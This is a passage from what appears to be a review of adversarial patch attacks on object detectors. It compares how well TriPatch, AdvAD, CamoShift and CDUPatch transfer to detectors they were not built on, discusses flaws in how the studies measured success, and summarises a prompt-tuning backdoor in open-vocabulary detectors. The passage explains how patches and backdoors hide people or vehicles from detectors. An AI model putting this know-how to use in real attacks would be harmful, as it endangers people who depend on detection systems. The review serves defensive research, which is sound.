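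TriPatch jointly minimises the confidence of "person" boxes, their overlap with the true person, and the overlap between confident boxes. Reducing the overlap between confident boxes should leave more of them after non-maximum suppression. Patches made on YOLO models lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 32 to 44 per cent on the INRIA pedestrian photographs and 14 to 24 per cent on COCO, where 100 per cent is the detector's own output on clean images.

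According to the paper's text, the columns of its results table show the attacked detector, but the table's labels indicate the opposite. These figures follow the text, which is more plausible. If the labels were right, a patch made on YOLOv2 would have cut Faster R-CNN's score on INRIA to 1.15 per cent, while a patch made on Faster R-CNN itself cut it only to 28.40 per cent.

AdvAD optimises a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and places it at the centre of each object. Of the three detectors in the test, only SSD is then unseen. The researchers also tried other pairs of surrogates, so each detector was left out once. The table gives the mAP on COCO in per cent:

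| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain white patch) | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 (unseen) | 21.00 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 (unseen) | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 (unseen) |
| All three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

The unseen detectors scored 12 to 26 points lower against the adversarial patches than against the white patch, so the attacks transferred substantially. Adding a detector to the surrogates helped the attack less than one might expect. YOLOv5 scored lower against a patch made without it (28.15) than against one made on YOLOv5 and SSD (33.09), so differences of a few points between rows may be partly chance.

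Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the attack's success to weights that adapt during the optimisation. At each step, the software lowers each surrogate's weight by its loss times the step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two surrogates have weights of 0.5 and losses of 2 and 1, a step size of 0.1 reduces their weights to 0.3 and 0.4, or 43 and 57 per cent after rescaling. The rule therefore favours the surrogate that the attack already fools more easily. Without it, the mAP of the three detectors rose by at most 0.4 points, so the rule explains little of the attack's success.

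The next table compares how the three studies tested Faster R-CNN against patterns made without it:

| | AdvSerial | TriPatch | AdvAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | One YOLO model | One YOLO model | YOLOv5 and SSD |
| Pattern | Clothing over 85% of the body | Patch on the body | Patch on every object |
| Images | Rendered people, seen from above | Pedestrian and COCO photographs | COCO photographs |
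| Measure | People missed at a confidence of 0.5 | mAP, clean output = 100% | mAP over all classes |
| Result | 4–30% missed | 14–44% left | 34% left |
| Unoptimised pattern | 6% missed | not reported | 46–53% left |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. A patch can lower mAP without hiding anyone, and TriPatch is designed to misplace boxes as well as lower their confidence. AdvSerial's measure also counts misplaced boxes as misses, but it doesn't count extra boxes.

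The missing control makes TriPatch's result harder to judge. In AdvAD's test, plain and random patches left Faster R-CNN with 46 to 53 per cent, so covering the middle of an object may by itself cause part of the loss. AdvAD's patch caused a further drop of about 12 points compared with the white patch, which is a real but moderate effect. The studies also differ in patch size, patch placement and choice of images, and only a test that changes one of these at a time could separate their effects.

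How well an attack on a classifier appears to transfer also depends on the measure. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested patches made on three older classifiers and reported that they "transfer well across all models". The accuracy of ResNet-50, which was not among the three, fell from 82.7 to 60.9 per cent. But the attack success rate was only 7.0 per cent, presumably because success required the attacker's chosen label, and it was 0.7 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/16. The patches often caused errors in an unseen model but rarely produced the label the attacker wanted. Such errors may be enough for an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign, but not for one who wants it to read a particular speed limit.

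Neither April paper settles whether printed patches transfer. AdvAD's physical tests consist of example pictures. TriPatch's tests used a 24 cm patch at no more than 1.5 m and did not compare surrogate and victim detectors.

### Detectors with an infrared camera

Some detectors combine images from an ordinary camera and an infrared one, which still shows people and vehicles in darkness or glare. A pattern printed in ordinary ink may be invisible in infrared, so the second camera should make attacks harder. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (September 2026), Zhu, Ming and colleagues attack the way such detectors match the two images.

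CamoShift puts a patch that resembles rust or dried mud on the object and estimates how it would look in infrared. It then moves the object in the infrared image by up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels, depending on the object's size, and fills in the background where the object was. The detector then receives evidence for the same vehicle in two places.

Hiding an object this way could just move the detection to the new position, so the group counts an attack as successful only if the detector doesn't report the object in either place. For YOLOv8, this stricter test lowered the success rate from 93.7 to 78.4 per cent. The next table gives the stricter rate for aerial pictures of vehicles. C2Former and COMO are detectors designed to align and combine the two images.

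| Attack made on | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 88.9% | 90.6% | 59.3% |
| C2Former | 82.8% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| COMO | 78.4% | 87.0% | 64.2% |

The attack works almost as well on detectors it was not made on. For instance, an attack made on C2Former works at least as well against COMO as one made on COMO itself. The attack's success here depends much more on which detector it targets than on which one it was made on. Training all three detectors on the same pictures may have helped the attack transfer, though the detectors in AdvSerial's transfer test also shared their training data.

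An older attack, CDUPatch, also transferred well in these tests, even though it uses only a patch, without the shift. Patches made on COMO succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time on COMO itself, 51.6 per cent on YOLOv8 and 56.6 per cent on C2Former, while random patches stayed below 6 per cent. The shift therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but it makes the attack stronger. In a test on COMO, adding the shift to a camouflaged patch raised the success rate from 44.2 to 60.2 per cent.

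The shift is also the least realistic part. CamoShift creates it by editing the infrared image, and no patch on a vehicle can move the vehicle's heat. The researchers point out that real cameras can show a moving object in different positions if they record at slightly different times. But an attacker on the ground does not control that timing, so the results are better evidence of a weakness in combining the two images than of what an attacker could do with a printed pattern.

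### Detectors that take text

The detectors discussed so far recognise a fixed list of classes. Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and GLIP find whatever the user names in a text prompt, including kinds of object they had no labelled examples of in training. They learn from text as well as images, so they may have less in common with the YOLO models and Faster R-CNN that attackers usually choose as surrogates.

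*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) shows a different way to attack open-vocabulary detectors. Users often adapt such a detector to a new task by training a small set of prompt values and leaving the model itself unchanged. An attacker who controls this training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Grounding DINO and GLIP mislabelled or missed objects when the trigger was present, while their accuracy on images without it remained high.

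A backdoor avoids the transfer problem because the attacker changes the detector to respond to a chosen pattern. But the attacker needs access to the detector before it is deployed, which someone with a printed sign at the roadside does not have. The study does not test whether a patch made on an ordinary detector would also fool an open-vocabulary one.
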